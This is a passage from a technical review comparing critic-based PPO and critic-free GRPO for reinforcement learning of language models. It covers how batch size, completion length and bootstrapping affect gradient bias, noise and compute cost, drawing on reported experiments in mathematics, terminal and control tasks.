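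Completion length affects both how much a token-level critic can reduce variance and how hard the critic's task is. Suppose the scores for a prompt have variance σ², and each of T tokens accounts for an equal share of it. A perfect baseline for the prompt leaves an average squared advantage of σ². A perfect token-level critic used only as a baseline halves this at any length, because less of the score remains uncertain at later tokens. With full bootstrapping, at λ = 0, it falls to σ²/T, which is σ²/100 for a 100-token answer and σ²/8,000 for an 8,000-token answer. The short answer therefore has much less to gain, but the critic's task is also easier, because a typical token changes the expected score by σ/10, compared with only σ/89 in the long answer.

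Real scores won't become predictable at such an even rate over a completion. The opening words of a refusal may determine most of its helpfulness score, and a critic could learn that quickly. But tone and clarity build up over the whole answer, and no single step ruins them the way one wrong move can make a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable.

Differences in preference scores between prompts also make a critic look better than it is. If average scores vary between prompts with a variance of 9, and scores for the same prompt have a variance of 1, a critic that predicts only each prompt's average has an explained variance of 0.9 over a mixed batch. This critic provides no information about individual tokens, and a group mean would do nearly as well. Measuring explained variance within each prompt, as EVPO does, avoids this problem but doesn't detect constant errors. If a critic's values are 3 points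 too high throughout a prompt, its explained variance is unaffected, but the error carries over into the advantages. Such errors are more likely with preference scores because their zero point is arbitrary.

BASIS has a related problem. Its first stage works with preference scores, because adding a constant to a prompt's scores raises the estimate by the same constant. But its second stage multiplies that estimate by the ratio of actual to predicted scores in the rest of the batch. If the rest of the batch scores 5% above prediction, a prompt with an estimate of −2 gets a baseline of −2.1, which is lower even though the policy has improved.

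Gong and colleagues nevertheless tried a version for continuous rewards on the HH dialogues. They trained the reward model on 5,000 preference pairs and used 2,048 prompts for reinforcement learning. Late in training, this version reached higher rewards than REINFORCE with no baseline or with a batch-mean baseline. They did not compare it with a group mean or a critic on this task, and they measured success by the same reward that the method was trained to maximise.

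The most direct evidence on token-level critics with preference rewards still comes from Ahmadian and colleagues. In their runs, a running average did at least as well as a critic, though the critic may have been badly trained. For answers as short as theirs, a baseline for each prompt probably provides most of the available benefit. For longer answers, a natural candidate would be a critic that takes the other completions and their scores as input, as in the CodeIO experiment, since it requires neither a checker nor a reference answer.

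## A controlled comparison of PPO and GRPO across batch sizes

The evidence on whether critics help is mixed. Ahmadian and colleagues got better results without a critic in 2024, while VAPO and EVPO outperformed critic-free methods on reasoning and games. Most such comparisons use a single batch size, the number of completions used for each policy update. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) argue that batch size partly determines which method performs better. They compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, jointly varying the batch size, the amount of bootstrapping and the task.

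### The runs

Both methods trained the policy with IcePop's objective, which drops tokens with extreme importance ratios, and neither used a KL penalty. They therefore differed mainly in how they computed advantages. "PPO" here means a critic with generalised advantage estimation, without PPO's usual clipping.

| | Control | Mathematics | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | network with two layers of 64 units | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
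| Task | balance a pole (Pendulum) or make a simulated robot run (HalfCheetah) | solve a problem | complete a job by running shell commands |
| Reward, given at the end | simulator's score | correct final answer | hidden tests |
| Longest episode | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
| Batch sizes | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128, 512 and 2,048 |
| Updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

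PPO's λ was set from the completion length H using VAPO's formula, λ = 1 − 1/(αH). At the first token of a long completion, this gives the final reward a weight of about e^(−1/α), which is 0.00005 for α = 0.1, 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5. VAPO itself uses α = 0.05, so it bootstraps from the critic more heavily than any setting in this study.

The setup also favored the critics for the language tasks. Wei and colleagues pre-trained them, used λ = 1 for their targets, and gave them inputs hidden from the policy. These inputs were a reference solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks.

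PPO sampled one completion per prompt and GRPO sampled up to 16, so batches with the same number of completions covered different numbers of prompts. This difference probably matters little, because Bansal, Mohri and colleagues found in *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization* that most of the noise in GRPO's gradient comes from differences between completions of the same prompt, and that the effective batch size is approximately the total number of completions.

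### Direction and noise

Larger batches average out random errors but not systematic ones. If a critic undervalues a good token and λ = 0, a batch of 4,096 completions lowers the token's probability just as a batch of four does. The mean squared error of a gradient estimate from B completions is the squared bias plus V/B, where V is the variance of the estimate from one completion, and only V/B shrinks as B grows.

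Squared error also counts mistakes in the gradient's length, which Adam-type optimisers largely cancel. It treats the shrinkage from GRPO's group mean as bias, for instance, although the direction is exactly right. Wei and colleagues therefore measure direction alone. Let g be the true gradient and μ the average of the estimator. They describe each estimator by two numbers:

c = the cosine of the angle between μ and g

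ν = V/‖μ‖²

An estimator has c = 1 when its average points in the same direction as the true gradient. The noise scale ν is the batch size at which the noise is as large as the average gradient.

To see how well a batch gradient points along g, take its component in that direction, which averages c‖μ‖. The mean squared length of the batch gradient is ‖μ‖² + V/B, or ‖μ‖²(1 + ν/B). Dividing the component by the square root of this gives the approximation

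expected cosine ≈ c/√(1 + ν/B)

While B is far below ν, quadrupling the batch roughly doubles the cosine. As B grows further, the cosine approaches c and stops there.

Suppose PPO has c = 0.7 and ν = 200, and GRPO has c = 0.95 and ν = 2,000. These values are invented, but they have the pattern one would expect of a critic that reduces noise and adds bias:

| Batch size | Expected cosine, PPO | Expected cosine, GRPO |
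|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 128 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 512 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| 1,940 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8,192 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| no limit | 0.70 | 0.95 |

GRPO needs about 540 completions to match PPO's cosine at 128. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for B gives the crossover:

B* = (c_PPO² ν_GRPO − c_GRPO² ν_PPO) / (c_GRPO² − c_PPO²)

With the values above, this is (0.49 × 2,000 − 0.9025 × 200)/(0.9025 − 0.49) = 799.5/0.4125, or about 1,940.

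Bootstrapping less should raise both c and ν for PPO. With c = 0.9 and ν = 600, the crossover moves to about 11,700, and GRPO's lead beyond it is at most 0.05. If PPO has the same c as GRPO and is less noisy, the curves approach the same limit without crossing.

That last case reconciles this account with EVPO, in which Pan and colleagues use explained variance to choose between the critic and the group mean as the baseline. EVPO uses λ = 1, so the critic's errors add noise but no bias. A larger batch divides the gradient variance by the same factor with either baseline, so the same baseline is better at every batch size. Batch size affects the choice once bootstrapping introduces bias.

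### The effect of length

A longer completion involves more random choices but still receives only one reward. To bound the resulting noise, Wei and colleagues start from REINFORCE without a baseline, whose gradient for one completion is

r Σ_t ∇log π(y_t | s_t)

Given the text before it, each term in the sum averages zero. The cross terms between different positions therefore vanish, and the mean squared length of the sum is the sum of the mean squared lengths. If each of these is at most C and the reward lies between 0 and 1, then

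V ≤ CH and ν ≤ CH/‖g‖² − 1

The upper bound on ν grows in proportion to length as long as the true gradient doesn't shrink. If both estimators' noise scales were ten times larger, the crossover batch would be too. But the bound is for an estimator with no baseline and doesn't cover bootstrapped advantages or group means.

Wei and colleagues then measured the noise scale of GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation, in the control tasks:

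| Actions per episode | ν in Pendulum | ν in HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

Noise rose with length, as the theory predicted, but the theory gave little indication of how much. When the number of actions increased eightfold, from 25 to 200, ν grew by a factor of only 1.2 in Pendulum and 2.1 in HalfCheetah. The variance of plain REINFORCE in HalfCheetah was only about 2% of the bound.

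The cosine formula did much better. Wei and colleagues used about two million episodes per frozen policy to compute a nearly exact gradient for comparison. They estimated c and ν from batches of 65,536 and used them to predict the cosine at six smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

The HalfCheetah measurements also mostly show the expected trade-off between alignment and noise. After the first 500 updates, PPO's average gradient was less well aligned than GRPO's in every comparison. The gap was larger with heavy bootstrapping, where PPO's alignment fell further as training went on. PPO was less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24 it was worse on both measures, so the formula would favour GRPO there at any batch size. These measurements describe a single step from a given policy. They can't show the result of thousands of steps, because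 the two methods soon train different policies.

### Who led at which batch size

Wei and colleagues count a method as leading if its mean score is higher by more than two standard errors, and call smaller differences ties. At the largest batch size, GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 control-task comparisons. Against PPO with α = 0.1 in Pendulum, GRPO took the lead at a batch size of 4 when episodes had 5 actions, 256 when they had 25, and 65,536 when they had 200. In HalfCheetah with 200-action episodes, PPO with α = 0.5 or 1.5 still led at a batch size of 65,536.

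PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 throughout, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a critic used only as a baseline worked as well in these tasks as one with light bootstrapping.

The language-model results follow a similar pattern. The table gives the average over five benchmarks for mathematics and two for terminal tasks, in per cent:

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
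|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 at 16, though few people would train a language model with batches that small. At 256, the lead was down to 0.8. At 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO beat the α = 0.1 version of PPO and led or tied the other two. Batch size mattered more than the method, since GRPO gained eight points between 4 and 1,024, though it also trained on 256 times as many completions.

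On the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and all three methods tied at 2,048. Each figure comes from one training run. The standard errors reflect only repeated evaluation of the finished model, and differences between runs may well be larger. At a batch size of 512, for example, PPO with α = 0.5 was 4.3 points ahead of PPO with α = 1.5 on the validation tasks but 1.3 points behind on the test average. But both versions of PPO beat GRPO at 128 and 512 on validation and test, so the finding that PPO did better at these batch sizes is more reliable than the estimates of how much better.

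In mathematics, PPO seems to have benefited very little from the critic's access to the hidden information. When Wei and colleagues trained PPO with α = 1.5 and an ordinary critic, the benchmark average stayed within 0.3 points of the result with the informed critic, although the informed critic explained 97% of the variance at the last token and the ordinary one 53%. The two critics were almost equally accurate near the start of a completion, which may be why the policies hardly differed.

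They did not repeat this check on the terminal tasks, where it matters more. Venkatraman and colleagues saw the largest gain from hidden information on Sudoku, which also takes many turns. PPO might therefore have a smaller lead on terminal tasks if the critic can't see the tests during training.

### What a critic costs and saves

On the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and a batch of 128 slightly outscored GRPO with a batch of 512. Wei and colleagues estimate that the PPO run needed 91 GPU-hours and the GRPO run 342. Generating text and waiting for the sandbox took up about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours, so a method that needs a quarter of the completions uses much less GPU time even with a second network.

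The estimate excludes critic pre-training, which took about 50 GPU-hours and was done once for all the PPO runs. Adding all of that time to a single PPO run brings its total to 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's 342. At a batch size of 2,048, the critic no longer reduced the number of completions needed, and GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

Comparisons between batch sizes have a weakness, however, because every run in a setting made the same number of updates at the same learning rate, so runs with larger batches used more completions. A GRPO run with a batch of 128 and 800 updates would have used as many completions as the run with a batch of 512 and 200 updates. With a lower learning rate, it might have done just as well, because noise also averages out over many small steps.

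Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, where they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO. With the learning rate raised in proportion to the square root of the batch size, runs with batches from 512 to 8,192 completions learned about equally fast per completion. But when they doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 without changing the learning rate, GRPO needed 67% more completions to reach the same accuracy.

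By the square-root rule, increasing the batch size from 4 to 4,096 requires a learning rate 32 times as high, but Wei and colleagues kept it at 10⁻⁶. Both methods used the same rate, so the comparison within each batch size is fair in that sense. But if the rate was too high for a batch of 4, it would have hurt the noisier estimator most and exaggerated PPO's lead there. If it was too low for large batches, GRPO would appear to need more compute than necessary to reach the same score. The factor of almost four in GPU-hours is therefore best read as a result for one training recipe.

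Li and colleagues also ran PPO, on a different model, and noticed that the policy's gradient norm fell as the batch grew while the critic's stayed nearly flat. The gradient norm is only an indirect sign of noise, but if this difference means that critics benefit less from larger batches than policies do, it would be another reason for PPO's lead to shrink.

### The 2024 result and the later ones

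Batch size explains some of the disagreement about critics. Ahmadian and colleagues got higher rewards as they raised λ, and DeepSeek's PPO nearly caught up with GRPO when λ went from 0.95 to 1. Both results would be expected if heavy bootstrapping biases the gradient's direction. The answers in the 2024 study were also short, averaging at most about 100 tokens. If noise grows with length, a method without a critic should need only a modest batch to do well on them.

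In 2024, RLOO beat PPO by 32 points on one set of dialogues, whereas the most heavily bootstrapped PPO in Wei and colleagues' 2026 mathematics runs never trailed GRPO by more than 2 points. No plausible change in batch size would account for that difference. The more likely explanation is still the poor state of the 2024 PPO run, which produced 16-token answers. The 2026 critics were also much better prepared, so the new study doesn't show how a critic trained as in 2024 would perform at any batch size.

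The later results in favour of critics also fit only partly. VAPO used a batch of 512 and led DAPO by 10 points. The mathematics runs suggest a lead of a point or less at that size, so most of VAPO's gain must come from its longer completions or its other changes. In tests by Pan and colleagues, PPO was well ahead of GRPO on tasks with many turns and about level on mathematics. The same difference between tasks appears here, where PPO and GRPO tied at a larger batch size for terminal agents than for mathematics.

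Outside language models, *Group Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) had already found that PPO did better with few parallel episodes, but did worse with many, than a version that replaced its critic with the group's average return at each time step. In HalfCheetah with 4 parallel episodes, PPO scored 1,346 and the group baseline 1,032. With 128 episodes, PPO scored 1,517 and the group baseline 2,774. In long control tasks, however, *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) found that GRPO stayed well behind PPO and that smaller groups did better than larger ones. Its groups could mix unrelated episodes, which makes their average a poor baseline.

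The comparison also used only one model per language task, which is a narrow basis for general advice. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) found that each common refinement, including larger batches and more completions per prompt, gave almost no improvement over a minimal baseline for some combinations of model and dataset.

### Continuous scores

None of the rewards in the study came from a preference model. Wei and colleagues did not measure c and ν for PPO and GRPO in preference training, so the batch size at which a critic would stop helping there is unknown. GRPO's noise scale doesn't change when all the rewards are shifted or multiplied by a constant, but PPO's depends on the critic's errors. Preference scores have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt, so a critic that has not yet learned those offsets would make PPO noisier and would stop helping at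 a smaller batch size.

The control tasks had continuous rewards, as preference training does, and provide a rare direct test of GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With binary rewards and at most 16 completions, a group with mixed results has a standard deviation of at least 0.24, so the division can change the relative weight of these groups only by a factor of about two. Continuous rewards have no such minimum. In Pendulum with 25 actions, the standard deviation of a high-variance group (95th percentile) was 22 times that of a low-variance one (5th percentile) early in training and 657 times by the end, and GRPO performed worse with the division than without it. In the other five control settings, the two versions scored within 0.003 of each other. This suggests checking how much the spread of preference scores varies between prompts before dividing by it.
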